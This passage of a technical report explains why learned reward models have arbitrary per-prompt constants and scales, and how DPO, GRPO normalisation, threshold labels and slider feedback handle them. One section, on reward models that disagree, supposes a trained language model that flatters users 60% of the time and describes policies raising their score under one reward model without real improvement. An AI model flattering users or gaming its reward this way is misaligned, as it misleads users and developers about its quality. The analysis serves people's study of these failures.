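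A trained reward model still outputs definite numbers, so each prompt has a particular constant, which depends on how the model was initialised and trained. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, one of which is the length of the prompt. Both responses in a pair have the same value of that feature. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two feature vectors, so the weight on prompt length keeps its initial value. In a full neural network the features change too, and the constants drift as a side effect of fitting the margins. The constants aren't based on human judgements of one prompt relative to another in either case.

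The constant matters most when someone writes a requirement in terms of the reward. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study a language model that must serve its main users as well as possible while giving a protected group at least a minimum average reward. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If the four rewards above are the group's, and an existing model gives each response half of the time, its average reward in the first row is 3.5, which already meets a minimum of 3. In the second row no model can meet that minimum, because even the best responses average only 2.

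Latham and Moharrami point out that a requirement relative to the existing model, such as an improvement of at least 0.5, has the same meaning whatever the constants are. But it is a different requirement, because if the existing model treats the group terribly, a model that improves on it by 0.5 may still treat the group badly.

Their analysis assumes enough variety in the comparisons to determine every feature weight. This fixes the zero of the reward only for a given definition of the features. Adding the same vector to the features of every response to a prompt shifts all the rewards for that prompt equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

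### The reward inside direct preference optimisation

After fitting a reward model, a developer usually trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from a *reference model*, typically an earlier version trained on human-written examples. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x. For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · E[ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

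where both averages are over the model's own responses. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and τ sets the strength of the pull towards it.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

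r(x, y) = τ · ln[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + τ · ln Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the objective gives τ · ln Z(x) minus τ times the divergence of π from π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so π* maximises the objective.

The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the rearranged equation to skip the reward model. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible response. But τ · ln Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is one of the constants that cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared:

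P(A over B | x) = σ(τ · ln[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − τ · ln[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)]).

The developer can therefore adjust π directly until this formula fits people's choices. The free constant makes this method practical, although it complicates the use of thresholds.

The fitted policy has an implied reward, τ · ln(π/π_ref). If τ = 1 and the reference model gives each response half the time, the best policy gives the better response 88.1% of the time on both prompts above. The implied rewards are −1.43 and 0.57 on both prompts, whether the original rewards were 0 and 2 or 5 and 7.

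Each equivalence class contains exactly one reward of this form, provided that the reference model gives every response some chance. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so the implied reward r̂ must satisfy

Σ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r̂(x, y)/τ) = 1.

Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the sum by e^(b(x)/τ). Only one value of b(x) makes the sum equal 1, so this normalisation is harmless.

It still does not make rewards comparable between prompts. An implied reward of zero means training left a response exactly as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model already gave the better response 90% of the time, the implied rewards would be −1.91 and 0.09. People's preferences would be the same, but the better response would score 0.09 instead of 0.57 because its probability had less room to rise. A filter that kept responses with an implied reward above 0.5 would keep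 the response that scored 0.57 and reject the one that scored 0.09.

Comparisons determine the policy only for responses that people have compared. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference model produces each a third of the time, and people have compared only A and B, with a margin of 2 for A. With τ = 1, the policy must produce A 7.4 times as often as B to fit the data, but it can produce C with any probability. For example, a policy that produces A 8.8% of the time, B 1.2% and C 90% fits perfectly.

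### The pull towards the reference model is not choice noise

*Direct Preference Optimization* uses β for the strength of the pull. This report already uses β for the inverse temperature, so it uses τ for the strength, as Liu, Shi and Sun do.

Raising τ changes how far the trained model moves from the reference model, but it does not make the modelled person more consistent. If people pick A 88.1% of the time, the fit must reproduce a margin of 2, so doubling τ halves the difference between the log-ratios and leaves the predicted choice rate at 88.1%. τ is easy to confuse with an inverse temperature because both multiply a difference inside a logistic function.

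Now suppose people's true utilities are u and they choose with an inverse temperature of β. A reward model fitted without a separate β learns β times each utility margin. The trained policy's odds of A against B are then the reference model's odds multiplied by

exp(β · [u(A) − u(B)]/τ).

Only the ratio β/τ matters. With a utility margin of 2 and even odds under the reference model, the results are:

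| β (consistency of choices) | τ (pull) | How often people pick A | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 88.1% | 62.2% |

More careful annotators therefore push the model further from its reference, even if the difference matters no more to them than to careless ones. If they always pick A, the fitted margin grows without limit, as it does for any item that never loses. With enough training, direct preference optimisation then drives the probability of B to zero, no matter how large τ is.

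Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing τ by 10, so a developer who rescales a reward model, say to a standard deviation of one, must rescale τ by the same factor to keep the same policy. Adding a constant to all rewards for a given prompt requires no change to τ.

### Choosing a zero for each prompt

One way to fix the constants is to add a penalty while training the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) penalises the square of r(x, A) + r(x, B) for every compared pair. If the margin is 2, the penalty is zero when the scores are 1 and −1. The penalty depends only on the sum of the scores, so it does not push the margin up or down. A penalty on r(x, A)² + r(x, B)² would also shrink the margin, as any penalty on squared utilities does.

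With more than two responses per prompt, the centring penalty is no longer quite harmless. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 have pairwise sums of −2, 0 and 2. Adding a constant to the scores cannot make all three sums zero, so the penalty also shrinks the margins slightly. It also sets zero at the midpoint of whichever responses are in the data, so a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones are each centred on zero.

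Alternatively, a developer can leave the reward model unchanged and subtract the score of one fixed response to the same prompt. Using the worse response as the baseline turns both (0, 2) and (5, 7) into (0, 2). Any b(x) cancels, and every margin stays the same. A score of 2 then means "better than the baseline by 2", which is useful only if the baselines are about equally good across prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* treats the earlier practice of subtracting the score of a human-written response as a rough, one-sample estimate of τ · ln Z(x).

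A steadier baseline is the average score of several responses from the reference model, which Latham and Moharrami's relative requirement also uses. Direct preference optimisation implicitly subtracts a different kind of average, τ · ln Z(x). If rewards of 0 and 2 are equally likely, this average is 1.43 at τ = 1. It approaches the ordinary average, 1, as τ grows, and the maximum, 2, as τ shrinks to zero.

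Like the zeros for a fixed list of items, none of these baselines marks the point where a response becomes acceptable.

### Group means and standard deviations

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from the model in training. For each prompt the model writes a group of G responses, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Each response then receives an *advantage*,

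A_i = (R_i − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group),

and training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Subtracting each prompt's mean reward removes the free constant, so rewards of (0, 2) and (5, 7) both become (−1, 1). This doesn't change the aim of training. Training follows the gradient of the average reward, which equals the average of R · ∇ln π. Subtracting a baseline b from R subtracts b times the average of ∇ln π from this gradient, and that average is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

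That argument requires a baseline that does not depend on the response being scored, but the group mean includes that response. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this is harmless, because subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other responses, and the learning rate can absorb that factor.

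Some training methods discard groups in which all the responses get the same score, which biases the baseline. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers have an average success rate of about 15%. This makes the baseline too high, so a correct answer gets too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but doesn't remove it.

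The division has a larger effect, because it gives every prompt its own unit of reward even though the comparisons fix the unit. Rewards of (0, 2) and (0, 0.02) both become (−1, 1), although people pick the better response 88.1% of the time in the first case and 50.5% in the second. With two responses per prompt, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, only the sign of the difference remains. The division multiplies the second prompt's margin by 100. If training includes a separate penalty for leaving the reference model, this has the same effect as making the penalty 100 times weaker for that prompt.

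Bay and Yearick work out the effect of dividing by the standard deviation when a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)]. With large groups, training then maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the average of p. The slope of this function is 1/√[p(1 − p)], which is 2 at p = 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so a small improvement on a very hard or very easy prompt counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on a medium one.

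The change can reverse which of two improvements counts for more. Suppose a model could raise its success rate p from 50% to 60% on one prompt or from 1% to 8% on another, but not both. The gain in p is larger on the first prompt, at 0.10 against 0.07. Measured by 2 · arcsin(√p), the gains are 0.20 and 0.37, so the second improvement counts for more under GRPO.

### The dispute over the division

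Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, named this effect the *question-level difficulty bias* and proposed removing the division by the standard deviation. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, also removes a division by response length, so its overall results do not show the effect of the first change alone.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the bias from 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for one language model. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time supply 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because groups on such problems are often unanimous and then contribute no training signal. At that group size, 44% of all groups would be unanimous.

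*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) similarly found that, in training, how often a prompt produced a mixed group mattered more than the division. When hard prompts produced an update, the division scaled it up by about 17% more than for easy prompts. But hard prompts produced a usable update only 2.1 times per run on average, compared with 5.3 times for easy ones.

Supporters of dividing by the standard deviation see it as a way to choose the step size. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove for a simplified model that the average reward on a prompt curves less when its scores vary less, so training can safely take larger steps there. The division enlarges those steps automatically. The researchers guarantee faster learning when the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4, assuming that training on one prompt does not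 interfere with training on another. That assumption was nearly true at the start of their runs but not by the end.

In the experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the division made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, training with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the results with and without the division were statistically indistinguishable.

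Dividing by the standard deviation also gave better results on hard prompts in Bay and Yearick's simulation, where the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with it and 0.88 without. However, the standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every step. Unless the learning rate is lowered to compensate, part of the advantage may come from larger steps on all prompts.

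The step-size argument and the bias argument are compatible. If the model can eventually solve every prompt, both objectives lead to the same result and the division affects only how fast training reaches it. But when improving on some prompts means doing worse on others, the division changes which prompts the model ends up doing worse on.

The argument for dividing by the standard deviation is weaker for graded scores like those of a reward model. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the division can turn meaningless differences into strong training signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives these examples and reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward when training subtracted the mean and multiplied by a fixed factor of 6 instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback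 Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to express uncertainty accurately, and removing the division raised scores by 0.06 on average.

Without any division, though, the size of each update depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward, as *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out. It therefore subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Dividing every reward in the batch by the same number preserves the prompts' relative weights under the reward model.

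Direct comparisons give this compromise modest support. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation clearly beat dividing by the group's own for two Qwen3 models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) rated it marginally better than both dividing by the group's own and not dividing at all. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, compared the same three options and found no significant difference.

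Batch-wide scaling can still cause problems late in training. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), the advantages come from a second network that predicts rewards, and they shrink as the model learns to solve its training problems. Dividing them by their standard deviation inflated the small errors that remained, and subtracting the batch mean could turn a small positive advantage negative. Removing the normalisation improved results on new problems.

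Most of this evidence comes from mathematics problems graded by a checker, where 0 and 1 mean the same thing on every prompt. With a reward model, subtracting the group mean is more useful because it removes an arbitrary constant, but dividing by the group's standard deviation is riskier because it discards margins learned from people's choices.

### Equally accurate reward models that disagree

Even with the constants fixed, two reward models can fit the same comparisons almost equally well and train very different language models. Suppose a reference model flatters the user in 1% of its responses, so that about 2% of random pairs contain one flattering and one ordinary response. Two reward models agree on everything except flattery, which one scores 5 points above an ordinary response and the other 5 points below. Their accuracy on random pairs can differ by at most about 2 percentage points.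 With τ = 1, however, a language model trained on the first would flatter 60% of the time, and one trained on the second less than 0.01% of the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They trained reward models on the same comparisons. Some of the models differed in the random seed used for pretraining, and others only in the seed used for the later training on comparisons. The models performed similarly on ordinary test comparisons but gave very different scores to responses produced by training or selection for high reward. A language model could improve its score under one reward model without improving under another trained on the same data.

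Combining several reward models reduced the problem, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Some of the problem remained because all the models sometimes made the same mistake.

Depending on how developers combine scores from several reward models, the free constants can change which response wins. Suppose one model scores two responses 0 and 2, and another scores them 1 and 0. The responses average 0.5 and 1, and adding a constant to either model's scores leaves the second response 0.5 ahead. A cautious developer might instead use the lower of the two scores for each response, which makes the responses tie at 0. If the second model's constant is 5 higher, the lower scores are 0 and 2, so the second response wins. If it is 5 lower, they are −4 and −5, so the first wins. Taking the minimum is therefore meaningful only if every reward model's zero is set by the same rule.

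### Why theory limits the size of the reward

Theorems about how many comparisons a reward model needs usually assume a limit on the rewards. Latham and Moharrami use a weighted sum of features, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and a weight vector of length at most B. Rewards then lie between −B and B, and margins between −2B and 2B. The limit guarantees finite estimates even when some response has never lost. It also keeps the logistic curve from becoming too flat, which the proof needs in order to turn errors in choice rates into errors in rewards. Within the limit, the slope of the curve is at least

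γ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

Apart from a small regularisation term, their bound on the error in the weights is proportional to 1/(γ√N) for N comparisons. N must therefore grow in proportion to 1/γ², or roughly e^(4B), to keep the bound constant.

| B | Highest choice rate allowed | Smallest slope γ | Comparisons needed, relative to B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 35 |
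| 3 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5.3 million |

Like the cap on a robot's weights, B is an assumption about how consistent people can be. A small B gives a strong guarantee, but one that doesn't apply to anyone who is nearly certain of an answer. Raising B enough to cover almost everyone makes the guarantee so weak that it is almost useless.

The last column is pessimistic because the proof treats every comparison as falling on the flattest part of the curve. Even for a pair that does fall there, the usual standard error implies that the number of comparisons grows only with 1/γ, a factor of 43 instead of 1,800 at B = 3. That growth is still exponential in B. Latham and Moharrami add that the bound does not automatically cover neural networks that learn their features along with the weights.

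Large margins are common in practice. If a question has one correct answer, nearly everyone prefers it to a wrong one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(Rmax) Scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that the number of comparisons can grow polynomially, instead of exponentially, with the range of rewards if the learner can request new comparisons during training. Their algorithm looks for responses that win comparisons and keeps replacing the responses they are compared against with better ones. Once those are nearly as good as the best response, choices are close to even, which gives the most precise estimates of the margins. The learner never has to measure exactly how bad a terrible response is. A developer with only a fixed set of old comparisons cannot replace responses in this way.

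## Fixing the zero and the scale with answers beyond "which is better"

All the learners so far use only answers about which of two things a person prefers. A developer can also ask whether a response is acceptable, look for signs of how strong a preference is, or let people mark its strength on a slider. Some of this extra information determines quantities that comparisons cannot, however many are collected. The rest could also be learned from unlimited comparisons, so it helps only because comparisons are limited.

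### Disagreement that comparisons cannot locate

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, work with datasets in which several people judge the same pair of responses and often disagree. The Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a small margin, so they use the version of Thurstone's model that gives each response its own mean reward r and standard deviation s, where s is large if opinions of the response vary widely.

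Suppose 67.3% of people prefer A to B. All of these explanations fit:

| Mean of A | Standard deviation of A | Mean of B | Standard deviation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The controversial response is A in the top row and B in the next. Comparing more responses to the same prompt could show which one is controversial, but preference datasets often contain only two per prompt. The bottom two rows show the free zero and the joint scale of Thurstone's model, which remain however many responses people compare. Fang and colleagues prove this for one constant and one multiplier shared by all prompts. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant and multiplier.

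### Two thresholds

Now suppose people also judge each response separately and say whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. In the model, a person calls a response acceptable if its utility to them exceeds a threshold t₁, and good if it exceeds a higher threshold t₂. The share of people who place it above threshold t is Φ([r − t]/s). Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which the cumulative normal curve Φ equals the two observed shares. Then r − t₁ = s·z₁ and r − t₂ = s·z₂, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

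s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, the top row of the table predicts these answers:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| At least acceptable | 84.1% (z₁ = 1) | 84.1% (z₁ = 1) |
| Good | 50% (z₂ = 0) | 15.9% (z₂ = −1) |
| Standard deviation | 2/(1 − 0) = 2 | 2/(1 + 1) = 1 |
| Mean | −1 + 2 × 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 × 1 = 0 |

One threshold is not enough. The same share of people find A and B acceptable, and a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 fits that share as well as a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Adding the comparison helps, because the 67.3% result is possible only if A's standard deviation is twice B's. But the unit is still not fixed, because means of 3 for A and 1 for B, with standard deviations of 4 and 2, predict the same comparison result and the same shares above the threshold of −1. The second threshold rules these values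 out.

The threshold values of −1 and 1 are arbitrary. If the thresholds were 0 and 100 instead, A would have a mean of 100 and B a mean of 50, and every prediction would stay the same. The thresholds set the zero and the unit of the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius.

The method works only if people disagree, much as the Bradley–Terry model works only if they are inconsistent. If everyone gave the same answers, the labels would only sort responses into three bands. The method also works best when the thresholds are neither too close together nor too extreme. If B's shares are one percentage point closer to 50% in the data than they really are, the estimated standard deviation is about 4% too high with thresholds at −1 and 1, but about a third too high with thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1. With very extreme thresholds, nearly everyone gives the same answer.

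### When thresholds move

The new assumption is that "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing for every prompt and every person. Suppose people are stricter about medical questions and raise both thresholds by 0.5. The learner then scores every medical response 0.5 too low relative to non-medical responses. Comparisons between medical responses can't reveal this error, because it shifts all their scores equally.

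People may also differ in how strict they are. If both thresholds shift together from person to person with a standard deviation of 1, the shares for B become 76% and 24%. The learner treats this disagreement about standards as disagreement about the responses, so it infers a standard deviation of 1.41 for B instead of 1, and 2.24 for A instead of 2.

A strict person is equally strict about both responses, so strictness cancels when they compare the two. Comparisons can therefore be used to check the assumption. The inflated standard deviations predict that 64.7% of people prefer A, but the true figure is 67.3%. Detecting a gap this small would take well over a thousand comparisons.

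### Experiments with threshold labels

Fang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with known means and standard deviations. A network trained on comparisons and threshold labels recovered both, while networks trained only on comparisons did not. Even when the researchers changed 40% of the labels at random, the network did better than the same model trained without labels. The simulated thresholds never moved, so the experiment tests the effect of random mistakes, not of the systematic shifts described above.

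They then trained reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on four preference datasets. They scored each response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with one of two DeepSeek language models, and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores, without any human judgments of the thresholds. The table shows some of the results on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model gives the better response the higher score.

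| Training data | Parameters | Bradley–Terry | Mean and variance, no thresholds | With thresholds, three sources of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 71.7% | 73.2% | 78.4–82.1% |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
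| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |

The labels must have produced the large gains on MultiPref by adding information about which responses are good, not by fixing the zero and the unit. RewardBench tests only which of two responses has the higher mean, and adding a constant to both means or multiplying both by a positive number does not change that.

Some of that information probably came from the models that supplied the labels. Those models score 93.1%, 86.1% and 81.7% on RewardBench, and none of the competing methods used their judgements. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 83.1% with labels from the weakest of the three, which scores 81.7%, so copying the labelling model doesn't fully explain the result. Training a Bradley–Terry model on the same judgements, converted into comparisons, would show how much the thresholds contribute.

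On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the thresholds improved the 8-billion-parameter models by at most 1.4 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. In one case with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%.

The thresholds' more distinctive benefit is that they show how much opinions vary, which a cautious developer can use. A has the higher mean utility, but B ranks higher by the utility that 90% of people would exceed, which is −1.28 for B and −1.56 for A. The cautious ranking depends on which response is more controversial, and a single comparison cannot show that. When Fang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, cautious rankings like this led to better choices, as measured by another reward model.

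The learned spread is harder to interpret in these experiments. Each source gave a response one score, so the labels contain no disagreement between people. The spread a network learns from them partly reflects how hard the source's score is to predict.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also adds absolute labels ("good", "normal" and "bad") to comparisons. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, and training with the labels shifts probability towards the matching part of that scale. The aim is a score that developers can use as an acceptance threshold, which Bradley–Terry scores do not provide. Across four model sizes, the labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Such benchmarks mostly test relative judgements, so they are a poor measure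 of whether the absolute scale works.

### Ranking preferences by strength

Absolute labels require extra questions. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses signs of preference strength that a dataset may already contain, such as how quickly someone answered or how many people agreed. It assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one person, stronger preferences tend to produce stronger signals.

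Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds a reference entry with a margin of zero at the bottom. It then fits utilities that make this ranking likely. The model treats a ranking as a series of picks, where an entry's chance of being picked next is proportional to e raised to its margin.

Suppose the commuter chooses the bus over the train quickly and the walk over the bus slowly. Under the margins from the first section, 0.70 and 0.29, the probability of this ranking is

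e^0.70/(e^0.70 + e^0.29 + 1) × e^0.29/(e^0.29 + 1) = 26.5%.

The opposite order of strength has a probability of 20.5%, so the response times favour utilities with a larger first gap. The reference entry ensures that the learner still uses which option won. When a group contains one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The reference entry sets the zero for *margins*, where zero means indifference, but not for utilities. Adding 100 to the utility of every journey changes no margin and therefore no ranking, so ResponseRank leaves the same constant undetermined as Bradley–Terry does. Similarly, when prompts are separate, ranking a preference between two poems above a preference between two programs relates the sizes of the two margins but does not establish whether the poems are better than the programs.

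How much the ranking adds depends on the choices. If the commuter never errs and we set the utilities of the walk and the train to 1 and 0, we can learn from comparisons, however many we collect, only that the bus lies somewhere in between. If we also know that the commuter's preference for the bus over the train is stronger than that for the walk over the bus, we can place the bus above 0.5. With a rich enough set of items, a complete ranking of the gaps determines utility up to the choice of zero and unit, as choices between lotteries do.

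If the commuter's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known β, unlimited comparisons already determine every margin. The ranking then improves the estimates only when data are limited, for example to one answer per pair.

### Are fast answers strong ones?

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices. They trained each learner on 50 comparisons from five groups with very different typical response times. In one condition, choices and times came from the drift-diffusion model, a psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option clearly enough. The table gives the accuracy on new comparisons.

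| Simulated choices | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, all groups pooled | ResponseRank, times shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Bradley–Terry noise | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's performance using 61–83% of the data. But pooling the groups, which made a fast person's weak preferences look strong, worked worse than ignoring response times.

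The simulations assume that stronger preferences produce faster answers. Psychological experiments support this for simple choices, but it did not hold well in MultiPref, where people compare long texts. The researchers trained reward models on one answer per pair and tested them on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Signal of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
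| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Random | 47.7% |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers. Within one annotator's answers, they correlated only weakly with agreement (about −0.08) but more strongly with text length (0.47). The recorded times also included the time annotators spent rating several qualities and justifying their choices, so a simpler task might give more informative times.

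Using stated preference strength did not improve significantly on Bradley–Terry. Using annotator agreement did, and it matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, while Bradley–Terry learned from one, so the method saved pairs but not human effort. Bradley–Terry improved by only 0.5 points when given the same agreement scores as target percentages, which suggests that the ranking makes better use of them.

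Using agreement assumes that people agree most where the difference matters most to them, but Whitfill and Slocum's spelling-mistake example counts against this assumption.

### Marking strength on a slider

Before these methods, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, asked people how much they preferred one robot trajectory to another. People answered with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other. In the paper's model, the slider's position is proportional to the margin in reward between the two trajectories until it reaches the end of the slider. It reaches the end at some fraction of the largest margin between any two available trajectories, and this fraction can differ from person to person.

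For example, if a person moves the slider to the end at a margin of 5, margins of 1 and 2 produce positions of 0.2 and 0.4, and margins of 6 and 60 both produce 1. Doubling all the utilities also doubles the margin at which the slider reaches the end, so no position changes. The slider therefore fixes neither the zero nor the unit, but it does give the ratio between two margins, as long as neither position is at the end.

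For a fixed list of items and error-free answers, that is new information. For a robot whose utility is a weighted sum of features, it mainly saves time, because enough varied comparisons would determine the direction of the weights anyway. Each choice only rules out the weights on one side of a plane. If the learner knows where that person's slider reaches its end, an exact slider position below the maximum narrows the weights to those on a plane.

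In a driving simulation with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a choice between "A", "B" and "about equal". After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the average cosine similarity to the true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices. The slider's advantage was about as large when questions were chosen at random. The simulated users followed the slider model, with a little random noise.

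Two studies with 18 and 14 people then used a Fetch robot that served drinks. After ten questions of each type, the slider-trained learner predicted new answers significantly better, though these were also slider positions, which may have favoured it. People did not rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly higher, and they found the slider harder to use and no more expressive.

The model assumes that each person uses the slider consistently and proportionally. Pilot trials suggested otherwise, with an estimated noise of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. With that much noise, a person whose true position is 0.2 would mark a preference for the wrong trajectory about a quarter of the time. Wilde and colleagues suggest that their user model may be inaccurate, so some of this apparent noise could be a consistent habit that the model does not describe.

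## Combining several people's utilities

Most of the learners described so far fit one utility function, as if a single person had given all the answers. A developer who serves many people has to combine their utilities, usually by adding them. The sum depends on the unit in which each person's utility is measured, and comparisons do not show whether those units are equal.

Suppose Mia and Tom share a car to work and have to agree on one of four routes. Their separate choices determine each person's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Here are two common ways to set the zero and the unit.

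| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Route D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom, from 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **1.05** | **1.00** | **0.50** | **0** |
| Mia, centred, length one | 0.87 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Tom, centred, length one | −0.42 | 0.76 | 0.14 | −0.48 |
| **Sum** | **0.45** | **0.47** | **−0.15** | **−0.77** |

Neither rule changes Mia's or Tom's own ranking of the routes, but the sum of their utilities favours route A when they are scaled to the same range and route B when they are scaled to length one. On the same-range scale, moving from B to A raises Mia's utility by 1 and lowers Tom's by 0.95, so A has the higher sum whenever Mia's utilities get more than 0.95 times the weight of Tom's. Scaling to the same range gives them equal weight. Scaling to length one divides Mia's same-range utilities by 0.87 and Tom's by 0.81, which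 gives Mia's 0.93 times the weight of Tom's.

The weights also depend on which routes are on the list. If we add a route E that both like less than D, with utilities of −1 for Mia and −0.1 for Tom, Mia's range doubles while Tom's barely grows. After rescaling, B then beats A by 1.50 to 1.14, even though nobody would take route E. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes this sensitivity to options that are worse for everyone, which the economist Kenneth Arrow had pointed out in 1951. Scaling to length one is even more fragile, since listing route D twice in the original list is enough to make A win again, by 0.60 to 0.56.

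The choice of zero point for each person's utilities does not cause this problem, because adding a constant to Tom's utilities raises every route's sum by the same amount. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant, is the only way to combine rewards that always gives the same best policy, whichever of the equivalent rewards the learner fits.

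In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions on what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve, fitted weights for each person and averaged them. They describe weights that sum to one and weights of length one as equivalent. This is true for one person, but the two rules can give different averages. Suppose one participant cares only about survival after the transplant, and another cares equally about that and deaths on the waiting list. If each person's weights sum to one, the average puts 3 times as much weight on survival after the transplant as on deaths on the waiting list. If they have length one, it puts 2.4 times as much, because scaling to length one gives people with balanced priorities more total weight.

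The choice probably matters little for their main conclusion. The policy they optimised achieved 95% of the best utility possible in hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy, and it did better on nearly every objective taken separately.

### Looking for a common unit

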